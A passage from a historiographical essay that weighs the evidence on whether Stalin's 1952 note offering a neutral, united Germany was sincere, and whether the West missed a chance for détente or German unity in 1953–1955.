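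Steininger concluded that nobody can know whether there was a chance to reunite Germany, but that the West threw away the chance to find out. Much of the criticism answers the claim that an agreement was possible, rather than his claim that the West failed to test the offer. The Russian historian Aleksei Filitov thinks the note was not a serious offer, but he still called it a cardinal mistake not to use the note as an occasion for talks.

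Steininger's documents also weaken the claim that an agreement was possible. He found that the Western governments, after some hesitation, came to believe the note was serious, though that may be too strong, since Acheson still wanted talks to find out. The governments rejected the note because they did not want a neutral Germany. French diplomats called the idea very dangerous, and all three governments preferred a divided Germany with the western part on their side. If Steininger is right about what they wanted, Stalin's terms failed Larson's test of a missed opportunity even if the offer was sincere.

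Anyone who believes an agreement was lost therefore has to name different terms that might have satisfied Washington and Paris as well as Moscow. Otherwise, the claim has to be about what Germans lost, which was Sethe's real complaint. The roughly 18 million people in the GDR had no say, and many of them might have preferred neutrality to life under the SED.

### What the Soviet drafts contain

Historians had agreed that only Soviet documents could show what Stalin intended. In 1993 Gerhard Wettig became the first historian to report on the Soviet foreign ministry's files about the note. He concluded that Stalin wanted to turn the Germans against Adenauer and the Western powers, and that the operation was close to a war fought by non-military means. Wilfried Loth, who had argued since 1980 that Stalin was interested in a neutral Germany, read the same files and concluded the opposite. He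 published the most important papers in Zarusky's volume, with a detailed account of how officials had drafted them.

Mikhail Gribanov, who ran the ministry's department for the German-speaking countries, did most of the work. In February 1951 he began pressing for a draft peace treaty that Soviet diplomats could present at a conference of foreign ministers. The preparatory talks for that conference broke down in June, and in July Gribanov warned that Moscow was losing the initiative on German unity. He suggested publishing the main principles of a treaty instead. Stalin and the Politburo, the party's leading body, discussed the plan on 27 August and approved it on 8 September. Under the plan, the East Germans would first appeal to Bonn for all-German talks and later to the four powers for a peace treaty. The Soviet government would then present its principles.

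A commission of lawyers and German experts worked on the text. Molotov had lost the foreign ministry in 1949, but he still supervised German policy for the Politburo, and he sent drafts back several times. The table compares the first full draft treaty with the shorter texts that replaced it.

| Subject | Full draft treaty, about September 1951 | Later drafts, to January 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| German forces | 150,000 to 200,000 police with light weapons | Armed forces limited to defence |
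| Supervision | Four-power bodies, and a threat that occupation troops might return | Not mentioned |
| Reforms made since the war, including those in the GDR | Germany must secure and continue them | At first they were to stay in force, then the clause disappeared |
| Reparations to Moscow | 6,829 million dollars at 1938 prices | A general duty to make good war damage |
| Former Nazis | Safeguards against a revival of fascism | Equal rights, except for those serving a sentence |

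Loth saw these changes as proof that Moscow was serious, since officials were removing whatever the West would have rejected at once. The first draft even covered the Kiel Canal and the return of displaced persons, details that propaganda would hardly have needed. But almost every later change also made the text more attractive to West German voters, so a propagandist would have dropped the police force and the reparations figure too.

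A few changes to the draft would have pleased a Western government but not the German public, and these are the most useful for deciding between the two readings. In September 1951 the foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, toned down the draft's attacks on the Western powers. In October the drafters removed the Saar, an industrial region that France controlled, from the list of German territories, which would have pleased the French government and annoyed German nationalists. The removal is some evidence for Loth's reading, but it is not conclusive, because Gribanov also hoped to encourage French opponents of German rearmament.

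Wettig and Loth interpret a paper of 21 January 1952 very differently. The East German leaders had suggested that their parliament announce the principles of a treaty and that Moscow then publish the full text. In the paper, Gribanov and two colleagues objected. They feared that a planned campaign against the General Treaty would distract Germans from the question of unity, and that opponents would exploit any articles that were bad for Germany. They also wrote that publishing a complete treaty would restrict the Soviet government in possible negotiations with the Western powers.

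Wettig cited the worries about German opinion as evidence that the officials were not trying to please Western governments. Loth replied that these worries concerned the East German plan, not the wording of the note, and that Wettig had ignored the remark about negotiations. Loth's argument is stronger, because officials who thought talks impossible would have had no reason to protect their room for manoeuvre in them. But the remark is evidence only of what three officials thought, and by Loth's own account, Molotov had the argument cut before the paper went to Stalin.

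Stalin read that the proposal amounted to an indirect call for a conference of the four foreign ministers. After the East Germans made their appeal on 13 February, he waited more than three weeks before allowing the note to be sent. Loth thinks he was looking for signs that West Germans were responding, because he needed their pressure to get the Western governments to negotiate. If Wettig is right, that response was Stalin's aim from the start, so the delay fits both interpretations equally well.

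Gribanov's expectations fit Wettig's reading better, since Moscow would gain something whatever Bonn did. In July 1951 he wrote that Bonn would very probably refuse all-German talks, and that the GDR would then look like the champion of unity. If Bonn accepted, the East Germans could expose Adenauer by demanding an end to rearmament.

Two other historians doubted that the note had to be either an offer or a trick. Stein Bjørnstad, a Norwegian who did perhaps the most extensive research in the Russian archives, thought the Soviet leaders sent it as a trial balloon. Even afterwards, they did not know whether they would treat it as a basis for talks or as propaganda, and the Western refusal settled the question. This explains why the same files contain both careful preparation for negotiations and cheerful predictions of refusal. But almost any document would be consistent with this view, so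 it is hard to see what could prove Bjørnstad wrong.

Filitov argued that the note was really meant for the East German leaders, not the West. In other satellite states Stalin kept the local communists in line with purges and show trials, but these were risky in half of a divided country. He could frighten the East German leaders more easily by letting them think he might give them up. They would then be less likely to ask for a matching concession every time the Western powers gave Bonn one. The theory is ingenious, but it fits badly with the evidence that the East German leaders had helped to plan the campaign, because a threat they had helped to devise would have frightened them less.

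### Ruggenthaler's case for a bluff

Ruggenthaler (2007), in *Stalins großer Bluff* ("Stalin's Great Bluff"), used a different collection, the papers of Molotov's office, which Russian authorities had reopened in 2004. These are closer to the decision than the foreign ministry's files. Ruggenthaler also objected to Loth's use of Gribanov's drafts as evidence of Stalin's aims, because a department's job was to produce proposals whether or not Stalin agreed with them.

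He traced the idea to February 1951 and to Walter Ulbricht, the most powerful man in the SED. On 18 February Vyshinsky sent Molotov a memorandum about the West Germans who wanted their country to be neutral. He wrote that they were useful because they made it harder for the Americans to rearm West Germany. He also reported Ulbricht's view that the Soviet Union might itself propose neutrality to expose the American "warmongers". The memorandum listed Western leaders who opposed a neutral Germany but offered no ideas for changing their minds. Molotov underlined the words "concrete proposals" twice.

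Moscow also had good intelligence. Soviet agents were reading telegrams between the French foreign ministry and its embassies, and the reports that reached Molotov described an American government that would not change its policy. Ruggenthaler concluded that Stalin could offer neutrality without risk because he knew the West would refuse.

One of these reports can support either side. At the end of January 1952 the Soviet leaders learned that Adenauer had told his cabinet to speed up the EDC negotiations because he feared that Moscow might make a tempting new proposal and cause trouble in Washington and Paris at the last moment. Ruggenthaler asks why the Kremlin would then make one, knowing that Adenauer and the Americans would not welcome it. But Stalin could have concluded from Adenauer's fear that such an offer might work. The refusal was also less certain than Ruggenthaler suggests, since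 Acheson was ready to talk three months later.

Ruggenthaler's best-known evidence is a recommendation that Gromyko, then deputy foreign minister, made to Stalin in early March 1952. Gromyko wrote that proposing a neutral Germany would "complicate" the position of the three Western powers and the Bonn government still further. He also wanted to act before they signed the General Treaty. Ruggenthaler thinks this was the note's real purpose, and that Stalin could use the expected refusal to blame the West for dividing Germany while he consolidated the GDR.

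Steininger made the strong objection that this was a great deal to read into half a sentence. Any Soviet offer would have complicated the Western position, and a sincere one would have complicated it most. If an official planning a bluff would have written such a sentence nine times out of ten, and an official planning a real offer seven times out of ten, a reader who had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of a bluff from 50 per cent to about 56. The memorandum of February 1951 is better evidence, because it gives reasons for the idea and none of them is that Germany might actually become neutral. But it is a year older than the note, and Stalin could have changed his mind about what to do with the plan.

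Ruggenthaler's second argument is that Stalin had always intended to build an East German army and wanted it to look like a response to the West. Steininger and others had believed that Stalin decided to arm the GDR only after the West had answered the note, when he met the SED leaders on 1 and 7 April 1952. Ruggenthaler found that preparations had begun much earlier. In November 1951 the Politburo decided to train 220 East German pilots, starting in the second half of 1952. It also assigned ten more people to the Soviet military staff in Germany to prepare land, air and police units. The SED leaders had been planning for months to raise the subject in Moscow.

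Steininger explained the SED leaders' actions differently. He pointed out that Wilhelm Pieck, the East German president, learned about the note only on 9 March. Western acceptance would probably have ended the SED's rule, so its leaders had good reason to press ahead with socialism and an army before that could happen. Their proposals filled about 50 pages, but Molotov, who liked to mark important papers, wrote nothing on his copy, and nobody knows whether Stalin saw them.

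This answers only part of Ruggenthaler's argument. Fear of the note cannot explain why the Politburo in Moscow decided to train pilots four months before the note existed. But a government can make an offer and still prepare for it to fail. Stalin could have cancelled a training course that had not started, and his own terms allowed a united Germany to have an army. The Western governments were also organising West German troops that spring, and nobody takes this as proof that Acheson's interest in talks was false. The decision to train pilots shows that Stalin was not counting on an agreement, but not that he would have refused one.

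Ruggenthaler's third argument is about Austria. The four powers occupied it too, but it had had a single elected government since 1945. On 13 March, three days after the note, the Western powers proposed a "short treaty" under which all four would withdraw their troops. The Soviet government did not take it up. Ruggenthaler argues that Austria was the ideal place for Stalin to show he was sincere about neutrality, but that he did nothing. Vyshinsky told Stalin that they must not weaken the attention on Germany. The Austrian historian Günter Bischof had made the same comparison in 1991, before the Soviet files opened.

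Steininger replied that the short treaty for Austria was propaganda and that Moscow saw this immediately. Valerian Zorin, another deputy foreign minister, told Molotov that the West was trying to distract the world from the Soviet initiative on Germany. The Western powers wanted an unconditional withdrawal, with no reparations and no mention of Austrian neutrality. Steininger saw no reason why Stalin should have negotiated over Austria as well as Germany on those terms. The West had considered refusing to discuss Germany until Moscow accepted the short treaty, but dropped the idea at Adenauer's urging.

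Ruggenthaler himself wrote that the Western governments had worded their proposal so that the Kremlin would never accept it, so Soviet silence is poor evidence of bad faith. Vyshinsky's advice is weak evidence too, since a government with a serious plan for Germany would also have wanted people to concentrate on Germany. The broader point that Stalin could have made his own proposal on Austria is stronger. Withdrawing from Austria would have been more credible than a note because it would have been harder to reverse. He made no such move in 1952, and Austria did not get its treaty until 1955.

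Steininger also found an inconsistency in Ruggenthaler's larger argument. Ruggenthaler wrote that Stalin had no master plan for Eastern Europe and seized opportunities as they came, but also that Stalin had wanted a separate East German state since 1945 at the latest. If Stalin was an opportunist, it is hard to be sure what he would have done if the West had unexpectedly accepted his offer.

It is easy to confuse the answer Stalin expected from the West with the answer he hoped for, and both with what he would have done if the West had accepted. Ruggenthaler has good evidence about Stalin's expectations. The people who planned the note expected a refusal and thought they could profit from it. His evidence about Stalin's hopes is weaker because it comes mostly from other people's memoranda. He and Loth both have almost no direct evidence of what Stalin would have done after a Western acceptance,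 which is what the agreement claim depends on.

### Which document would end the dispute?

Historians and publishers have twice declared the dispute over the note settled. After Wettig's 1993 study, the historians Christoph Kleßmann and Bernd Stöver wrote that the decades-long dispute could now count as decided. Zarusky called this premature. In 2007 Ruggenthaler's publisher used almost the same words about his book, and Steininger replied in 2008 that the dispute was by no means decided. Both times, new files had shown how officials planned the note, and people treated them as also showing what Stalin would have done next.

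The most helpful document would be instructions for Soviet negotiators at a four-power conference. Loth would have the better case if Stalin had authorised his delegates to accept free elections under outside supervision, while Wettig and Ruggenthaler would if he had told them to drag out the talks and concede nothing. The Politburo approved a negotiating position for the Paris talks of March 1951, so preparing such instructions was normal. But there was no conference to prepare for in 1952, so Soviet officials may never have written any.

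A Soviet plan for what to do if the West accepted would be strong evidence that the offer was real. Moscow would have had to withdraw an army, decide the future of the SED leaders and make some arrangement for the East German uranium mines that supplied its bomb programme. A government that expected to leave would probably have put some of this on paper. If historians gain access to the relevant files and find no such plan, Loth's case that the offer was sincere will be weaker, though a government that thought acceptance unlikely might have left the planning for later.

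A record of Stalin explaining his real aims is less likely to turn up, because the Politburo kept no minutes. Ruggenthaler writes that by then Stalin read only the most essential papers and usually gave his orders orally. The Russian historian Vladimir Volkov concluded that nobody would ever learn Stalin's motives because the documents "simply do not exist", although he had seen only a small part of the material.

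Many files were also still closed when Ruggenthaler was writing. They included about 200 from Stalin's own papers, most of which contained key documents, and some of the Politburo's most secret decisions. The foreign ministry did not let researchers see its catalogues, so they could use only what the archivists chose to bring them. Ruggenthaler thinks this misled his colleagues, because the ministry had not released the February 1951 papers that best supported the theory that the note was a bluff.

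Soviet officials' recollections conflict, so they don't settle whether the offer was real. Vladimir Semyonov, a Soviet diplomat in Berlin who had worked on the plan, told a younger colleague years later that he had recommended it to Stalin as a clever move to drive the West into a corner, and he reportedly guaranteed that the West would refuse. According to this story, many in the Politburo thought the idea too risky, and Stalin agreed to it but warned that he would punish those responsible if it failed. He did not explain whether failure meant that the West accepted, as it would if the note was a bluff, or that the West refused. Gromyko lost his post as deputy foreign minister in June 1952, and Filitov considered whether this showed that Stalin was unhappy with the result. But Daniil Melnikov, a Soviet expert on Germany who said he had drafted one version of the note, insisted in 1990 that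 it had been an honest attempt.

The closest source to Stalin's own words is the record of his meetings with the SED leaders in April 1952. Bernd Bonwetsch and Sergei Kudryashov published the missing parts shortly before Ruggenthaler's book came out. They found that the SED had not acted on its own when it began building socialism in the GDR, but also that Moscow had no clear policy on Germany, which is close to what Bjørnstad had thought ten years earlier. The record is hard to use as a test of the note because Stalin was speaking after the first Western refusal, and to men whose careers depended on the GDR. Ruggenthaler named John Lewis Gaddis and Geoffrey Roberts among the historians who still believed that Stalin would have given up the GDR. Both had written after the first Soviet files became available.

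## Did the West miss a chance for détente after Stalin's death in 1953?

The argument over the Stalin Note is about what Stalin wanted, but after he died on 5 March 1953, four men who did not trust one another took over most of his power. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister, Beria ran the police, Molotov returned to the foreign ministry, and Khrushchev led the party's secretariat. Anyone who claims that the West missed a chance in the following months has to say which of these men would have made an agreement and whether he could have persuaded the others.

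### From Stalin's funeral to the hydrogen bomb

At Stalin's funeral on 9 March, Malenkov spoke of long coexistence and peaceful competition between capitalism and socialism. Within a week he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that agreement could resolve every dispute, including those with the United States. Roberts (2008) pointed out in *A Chance for Peace?* that little of this language was new. In April, Vyshinsky, now at the United Nations, proposed a peace pact among the five great powers, as he had in 1949. Malenkov had praised the same idea in October 1952, in a speech that Stalin edited. The new leaders departed further from Stalin in their actions, most importantly by pressing the Chinese and North Koreans to soften their terms for an armistice in Korea.

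On 16 April Eisenhower responded with a speech called "The Chance for Peace". He blamed the Soviet Union for the Cold War and asked it to prove its good intentions by ending the Korean War, signing a treaty to restore Austria's independence, releasing prisoners of war, negotiating seriously on arms control and letting the peoples of Eastern Europe choose their own governments. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, gave a harsher speech two days later. The Soviet leaders replied on 25 April in a long unsigned article on the front page of *Pravda*, the party newspaper. Two journalists drafted it, Molotov corrected it, and the members of the Presidium (the new name for the Politburo) commented on it. The leaders rejected Eisenhower's criticisms, though more politely than in Stalin's day, and offered to negotiate.

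On 11 May Churchill publicly called for a summit of the great powers. *Pravda* responded mostly favourably, but complained that he had ignored the wartime agreements on a united Germany. Washington opposed a summit, and the leaders did not meet until July 1955.

By then the Soviet leaders faced an emergency in East Germany. Since the summer of 1952 Ulbricht had been forcing farmers into collectives, imposing high taxes on small businesses and spending on heavy industry instead of consumer goods. More than 120,000 people left for the West in the first four months of 1953. The Presidium discussed the crisis on 27 May, and a Soviet resolution of 2 June ordered the East German leaders to stop rushing the transition to socialism. They announced a "New Course" on 11 June but kept a ten per cent increase in work norms, which in effect cut wages. On 16 and 17 June strikes grew into a nationwide revolt,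 which Soviet troops put down. An internal Soviet report counted about 450,000 strikers and more than 330,000 demonstrators.

On 26 June Beria's colleagues arrested him. The party's Central Committee denounced him at a full meeting from 2 to 7 July, and he was dead before the end of the year. The Korean armistice came on 27 July. On 12 August the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. Malenkov had told the July meeting that Beria was arranging the test without the other leaders' knowledge. Three days after the test, the Soviet Union proposed a German peace conference within six months and a provisional government for the whole country.

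### Why Eisenhower and Dulles asked for deeds

Eisenhower had been president for six weeks when Stalin died. His party had campaigned on hostility to communism, and Dulles had promised to "roll back" Soviet power in Eastern Europe. Richter (1992) writes in *Reexamining Soviet Policy Towards Germany During the Beria Interregnum* that Eisenhower and Dulles dismissed the changes in Moscow as cosmetic or insincere. They could see the public gestures, but the Soviet leaders took great care to appear united, so nobody in Washington could have known in early June that the Presidium had been arguing about whether East Germany should stay socialist.

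The administration debated whether to offer talks. C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, wanted him to propose a meeting of foreign ministers. Dulles feared that negotiations would wreck the European Defence Community, a planned joint army that the French parliament had not yet approved. Zubok (1992), in *Soviet Intelligence and the Cold War*, studied the reports of the Committee of Information, a small analytical staff attached to the Soviet foreign ministry. Its officials also predicted that Washington would put off negotiations because talks might endanger ratification. Dulles avoided a summit partly to protect the planned army, and he couldn't have been sure in 1953 that the French National Assembly would reject it anyway, as it did in August 1954.

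Washington was reasonable to ask for deeds from a government whose words it didn't trust. A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for an insincere party to perform, so it is evidence of sincerity. Malenkov's speeches required almost no sacrifice. Giving up claims on Turkey required little more, since Turkey had joined NATO and Stalin's demands had got nowhere. Withdrawing the Soviet army from Austria would have been a much better signal, and Eisenhower asked for the treaty that would have required it.

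But he also asked for free governments in Eastern Europe, which no Soviet leader of the time would have granted. A leader who sincerely wanted détente would have refused as firmly as one who was only playing for time, so Washington could not tell from a refusal which kind of leader it was dealing with. Roberts notes that Moscow met the other demands within two years.

Analysts at the Soviet Committee of Information called Eisenhower's speech "irritating and provocative" and thought Dulles had stated the same aims more bluntly. Some Soviet leaders saw the speech as a promising probe, but many feared that the West would take any concession as a sign of weakness. Zubok writes that nobody in the leadership risked openly approaching Eisenhower, and that the analysts' gloomy conclusion probably made a difference because supporters and opponents of a softer line were evenly matched. He infers this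 from the timing and the balance of power within the leadership, since the reports don't record how their readers reacted.

Zubok also thinks the Soviet side missed a chance. The French were already uneasy about German rearmament, and he argues that a Soviet offer of a treaty for a neutral Austria would have badly disrupted Western plans. Moscow didn't make that offer for almost two more years.

Charles Bohlen, who arrived in Moscow as American ambassador in April 1953, wrote in his memoirs twenty years later that he had been wrong not to recommend the meeting Churchill wanted. He thought it might have led to progress on some disputes, particularly Germany. Few Americans knew the Soviet leaders better, but he made this judgment after the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, which made the earlier inaction look much worse. Because he had no new evidence of what Malenkov would have signed,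 his regret better supports the claim that the West should have tested Soviet intentions than the claim that an agreement was possible.

### Beria and the men who accused him

The most dramatic version of the claim is that Beria, one of the most powerful men in Moscow, was ready to give up communist rule in East Germany in return for a neutral, united country. This was roughly the bargain that people had read into the Stalin Note, but the main evidence that Beria wanted it comes from the men who arrested him.

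At the July plenum, Malenkov said that the rest of the leadership had wanted to slow down the building of socialism in East Germany, while Beria had wanted to abandon it. Khrushchev went further, accusing Beria of wanting to hand 18 million Germans to the Americans and suggesting that foreign spies might have given him the task. Molotov and Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, made similar charges. The transcript, which a Soviet journal published in 1991, records what these men said at the time, but they were trying to justify the arrest of a colleague who was not there to answer. The German charge was also secondary to the claim that Beria had been plotting to seize power.

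Suppose a historian who hasn't yet read the transcript thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beria favoured the trade. If he did, there is perhaps a 95 per cent chance that his accusers would have said so. If he didn't, there might still be a 60 per cent chance that they would have invented or exaggerated the charge, because the revolt in East Germany made it so useful. Reading the accusation should then raise the historian's estimate from 50 per cent to about 61. The figures are guesses, but they illustrate how little an accusation proves when the accusers had good reason to make it anyway.

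Richter compared the transcript with later recollections by Molotov, Khrushchev and Gromyko, and with interviews that he and others had conducted with Malenkov's son and a former aide. The three Soviet leaders all said that Beria favoured the trade. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Molotov and Khrushchev had made the accusation in 1953 and Gromyko had been present at the plenum. By the time they gave interviews or wrote memoirs, the story had been official for decades.

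Khrushchev remembered Malenkov as Beria's partner in the proposal, Molotov remembered him keeping quiet and then wavering, and Gromyko remembered him opposing it. Malenkov's son and his aide told Richter that Malenkov had favoured a united, neutral Germany, but Richter suspected that German reunification in 1990 had influenced their memories. Richter relied most on Molotov, partly because his account of the debate was closest in wording to the instructions that the Soviet leaders sent to East Germany. But Molotov claimed that his own ministry had drafted those instructions. If so, the similar wording may show only that he remembered his own side of the argument.

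Khrushchev also used the charge against other rivals. In February 1955, when Malenkov lost the premiership, Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that it was naive to think of giving up East Germany for a neutral state. In 1963 he claimed publicly that Malenkov and Beria had both wanted to liquidate the East German state. He may have been right about both of them, but his claims are weak evidence of what either man believed because he made the same accusation against each opponent after defeating him.

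Events in East Berlin are better evidence that Beria's fall mattered. Richter found that the attack on Ulbricht continued after the uprising. On 25 or 26 June, a commission of the East German party proposed abolishing his post of General Secretary. Within days of Beria's arrest, the Soviet representatives in Berlin had turned against Ulbricht's critics. In late July, Ulbricht removed the two most important critics from the leadership. One was Wilhelm Zaisser, the head of the security police, whom Richter thought Beria had almost certainly influenced.

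But the Soviet leaders could have replaced Ulbricht without giving up East Germany. The Cold War International History Project's *Leadership Transition in a Fractured Bloc* (1998) describes a meeting on the eve of the uprising at which they pressed very similar reforms on the Hungarians and humbled the Hungarian party leader, Mátyás Rákosi. Molotov told the Hungarians the matter concerned all the communist states of Eastern Europe. Nobody was proposing to trade Hungary to the West, so the New Course isn't by itself evidence of a plan to trade East Germany. It may have been an attempt to save communist rule by making it less hated.

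### What Malenkov prepared for the East Germans

A statement Malenkov prepared before Beria's arrest is more useful evidence than anything Beria's accusers said. It was for talks with the East German leaders, who came to Moscow on 2 June, and Roberts later translated it. Malenkov wrote that a united Germany was possible only as a "bourgeois-democratic state", and that anyone who thought Moscow raised the question of unity for propaganda was profoundly mistaken. He argued that the Soviet leaders had to choose between building socialism quickly in the GDR, which would lead to a third world war, and uniting Germany as a peaceful capitalist democracy.

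Malenkov, the prime minister, had been ready to tell foreign communists something very close to the policy for which he and his colleagues condemned Beria a month later. This suggests that their accusation was at least partly true but misleading, because they presented the policy as one traitor's idea.

Yet the Soviet resolution of the same date, which Malenkov, Molotov and Beria drafted together, had a different emphasis. It ordered the East Germans to correct their mistakes, strengthen the GDR and campaign for unity, and ended by telling them to divide their opponents as much as possible. Richter, who wrote before Malenkov's statement came to light, concluded from the resolution that the leadership had already decided against a trade and would accept unity only on socialist terms. He noticed a possible loophole, though, because all measures to strengthen the GDR were to depend on conditions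 there, in Germany as a whole and abroad, so the leaders could have reconsidered.

Malenkov may have been speaking for himself, or for a majority that then changed its mind. He may also have wanted to frighten Ulbricht into obeying, which is how Filitov explained the Stalin Note. What Malenkov told an ally is better evidence of what he wanted that ally to believe than of what he would have conceded to Dulles. He also did not explain who would supervise elections or what would happen if voters chose a government that wanted to join NATO, which were the terms that mattered most to the West.

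Even if Beria's accusers told the truth, a deal in June was unlikely. According to Molotov, Beria failed to win the Presidium over, withdrew his proposal and accepted the foreign ministry's draft. He had therefore lost the argument on Germany before his arrest. To rescue his plan, an American offer would have had to reach Moscow and change several minds there in the month between the Presidium's meeting and his arrest.

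### How much could have changed?

Richter concluded that there was no realistic chance of reuniting Germany in 1953. But he thought that Soviet decision-making was more fluid than Western scholars had realised, and that a summit might have improved relations even if Germany stayed divided. This claim about détente needs much less evidence than a claim about reunification, because a summit would have helped if the leaders had left it less afraid of each other or had agreed on something smaller.

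Kramer's 1999 articles traced how the struggle for power in Moscow and the upheavals in Eastern Europe affected each other. According to the Journal of Cold War Studies, which published them, the speed of the changes he described helped to inspire *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, a 2006 book edited by Klaus Larres and Kenneth Osgood. Its contributors examined both the obstacles to détente and the openings for it. In their own work, Larres has taken Churchill's hope for a settlement seriously, while Osgood has emphasised how far Eisenhower used the language of peace to compete for world opinion. Both views can be right, in which case Churchill had no partner in Washington for the settlement he wanted.

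Roberts cites the book, especially Kramer's introduction, for what he calls the consensus among historians. On this view, the prospects for détente improved somewhat after Stalin's death, but any chance of ending the Cold War was fleeting at best, and many writers think the June uprising ended that chance by convincing Moscow to prop up the GDR. Leffler, in his study of five turning points, also thought the attacks on Beria showed how strongly ideology, past experience and the balance of power worked against a united Germany.

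Roberts disagrees about the timing, arguing that Moscow campaigned for German unity and a European security treaty until late 1955, and that the Soviet leaders were open to a real compromise. He builds on work by several Russian historians and on foreign ministry files that he read between 2004 and 2008. His most unusual claim is that Molotov, whom many historians had considered the leading hardliner, was the main supporter of a settlement, and that Khrushchev prevented it.

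The files show that officials returned to the German question soon after Beria's fall. Gromyko sent Molotov new proposals on 30 July, and the note of 15 August repeated most of what the ministry had worked out in the spring. But it left out the earlier proposal that foreign troops leave as soon as a provisional government existed. A week later Moscow promised the East Germans an end to reparations, cancelled their debts and offered them loans. The Soviet government was campaigning for German unity while strengthening the East German state, and either policy could have been a fallback in case the other failed.

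The ministry drafts from 1953 and 1954 are hard to interpret, as are those from 1952. In April and May 1953 officials recommended a new proposal on Germany largely because it would help Moscow regain the initiative from the West. In January 1954 the first aim in Molotov's draft instructions for talks in Berlin was to exploit divisions among the Western powers and prevent West German rearmament. Roberts is right that a government can seek a propaganda success and an agreement at once. But the files he used contain far more evidence of what Molotov was ready to propose than of what the Presidium would have accepted, and he had to admit that what was said at several important meetings is unknown.

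Richter portrays Molotov as a convinced Stalinist who believed that a capitalist Germany could never be neutral and that gentle language was useful for dividing the enemy. This is nearly the opposite of Roberts's portrait. Richter relied heavily on conversations from the last decade of Molotov's life, when Molotov was defending his record, while Roberts relied on documents from the time of the events. The documents are better evidence of Molotov's policy, but they don't rule out Richter's explanation of it, because a man who expected conflict with capitalism might still have wanted West Germany out of NATO badly enough to make concessions.

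Mastny was more doubtful that Western friendliness would have helped. In a 1996 book on Stalin's last years, quoted by the Cold War International History Project, he argued that only "irresistible Western pressure" during an internal crisis might have changed Soviet policy significantly. This is the kind of tougher alternative that Jervis wanted historians to consider. June 1953 did bring an internal crisis, but Zubok's evidence suggests that pressure could have had the opposite effect, because fear of looking weak was one of the main reasons Soviet leaders refused concessions. Mastny's later chapter for *The Cambridge History of the Cold War*, *Soviet foreign policy, 1953–1962* (2010), opens with a section called "A missed chance" and treats the period as one of real promise. He explains its failure partly by the leaders' Marxist-Leninist beliefs about other states and partly by the enormous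 personal power of whoever ruled.

More recent writers have not settled the matter. In *The Last Days of Stalin* (2016), Joshua Rubenstein again criticised Eisenhower and Dulles for responding too cautiously to the new leaders. His criticism of American policy can be fair even if Richter is right about Germany.

### Berlin in 1954, Vienna and Geneva in 1955

The two sides eventually held the talks that Churchill's critics had postponed, and historians use the results to judge what earlier talks might have achieved. The foreign ministers met first, in Berlin, from 25 January to 18 February 1954. The Western ministers wanted free elections throughout Germany before anything else. Molotov wanted a provisional government, formed from the two existing ones, to organise the elections, and he wanted a united Germany to stay out of the European army. He also proposed a European security treaty with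 the United States as an observer. The Western delegations laughed aloud, though Molotov said afterwards that he was willing to change the clause.

In private Molotov was more flexible. At dinner on 6 February he told Dulles that the two sides might agree on a small German army and a German government that was not directed against any of the four powers. In March the Soviet government offered to discuss joining NATO. Molotov told his colleagues that the West would probably refuse and embarrass itself, but that acceptance would be a great success because it would change the character of the alliance. Western governments refused in May.

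The Berlin talks are evidence that Soviet terms for Germany had changed little since 1952 and that Western governments still found them unacceptable. But they are a poor guide to what talks in May 1953 would have produced, because by the time they opened, Beria was dead, Ulbricht was secure again, and the party's Central Committee had formally condemned the idea of abandoning socialism in East Germany.

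Dulles went further, telling the National Security Council on 26 February that Germany and Austria could not become neutral because Moscow would accept nothing less than full control of both. He was wrong about Austria. At Berlin Molotov had insisted on keeping a token force in Austria until there was a German peace treaty, but in February 1955 he dropped that condition, provided there were guarantees against another union of Austria with Germany. The Austrian chancellor went to Moscow in April and promised permanent neutrality, and the four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty in Vienna on 15 May. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its army by the end of the year.

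The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 was the kind of concession Eisenhower had asked for as evidence of Soviet good faith. It showed that Stalin's successors could give up occupied territory in return for neutrality, so an Austrian settlement is the concrete agreement that more active diplomacy could most plausibly have brought about sooner. Still, Austria had no communist government for Moscow to abandon, and it was far less important than Germany. Because the treaty came as West Germany was joining NATO, supporters of Dulles can argue that Western firmness produced it, while his critics can argue that the West could have had it earlier by accepting Austrian neutrality.

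Some of the Soviet evidence on Austria, like the evidence against Beria, comes from accusations by political rivals. At another plenum, in July 1955, Khrushchev and his allies accused Molotov of obstructing the Austrian treaty, and historians often repeat the charge. Roberts found that Gromyko and other officials in Molotov's own ministry had first proposed separating the treaty from a German settlement that January. Molotov admitted only to delay and some minor objections. He was defending himself, but the ministry's files mostly support his account in this case.

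The Geneva summit of July 1955 was closest in form to the meeting Churchill had wanted. The leaders got on well but agreed on little except that their foreign ministers should meet again in October. A summit in 1953 might also have improved the atmosphere without producing a settlement. But in 1953 Western leaders would have been bargaining before West Germany entered NATO, and possibly with Malenkov. Khrushchev considered Malenkov too easily influenced to send to such a meeting.

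The foreign ministers' conference that autumn provides the best evidence of how the Soviet leaders responded to a real offer. American officials had found that 38 per cent of people polled in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany would favour replacing NATO with a security system that included both superpowers, while 19 per cent preferred to keep NATO. Under pressure from public opinion, the Western governments offered Moscow a security treaty in return for free elections and German unity. Dulles spoke of a remarkable degree of agreement on security. Molotov returned to Moscow and, on 6 November, asked the Presidium to let the two German states prepare for elections, provided that a united Germany would be neutral.

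Khrushchev refused, and the others backed him. He said the East Germans would feel betrayed, and the next day he said, "We want to preserve the system formed in the GDR." Molotov had defended his plan partly on tactical grounds, arguing that Germans must not think only the West favoured elections. This record is far more direct than anything historians have for 1952, but it still doesn't show whether Molotov expected an agreement.

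Khrushchev's reasoning in November matched what he had said at the plenum in July 1953 and again in February 1955, so he probably would have opposed giving up East Germany at any time in those years. It is less certain that he would have prevailed in the spring of 1953, before he dominated the leadership. He also told the Presidium that the Western powers had rejected elections on Soviet terms a year earlier and that the position had since changed. This somewhat supports Roberts's argument that an earlier, more flexible Western reply might have received a different answer.

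Roberts thinks a compromise was entirely possible given some trust and goodwill on both sides. That condition weakens his counterfactual, because the lack of trust was a large part of what had to change. He also has to identify terms for Germany that both sides would have preferred to no agreement. Western governments insisted that a united Germany be free to join NATO, and every Soviet leader refused to allow that.

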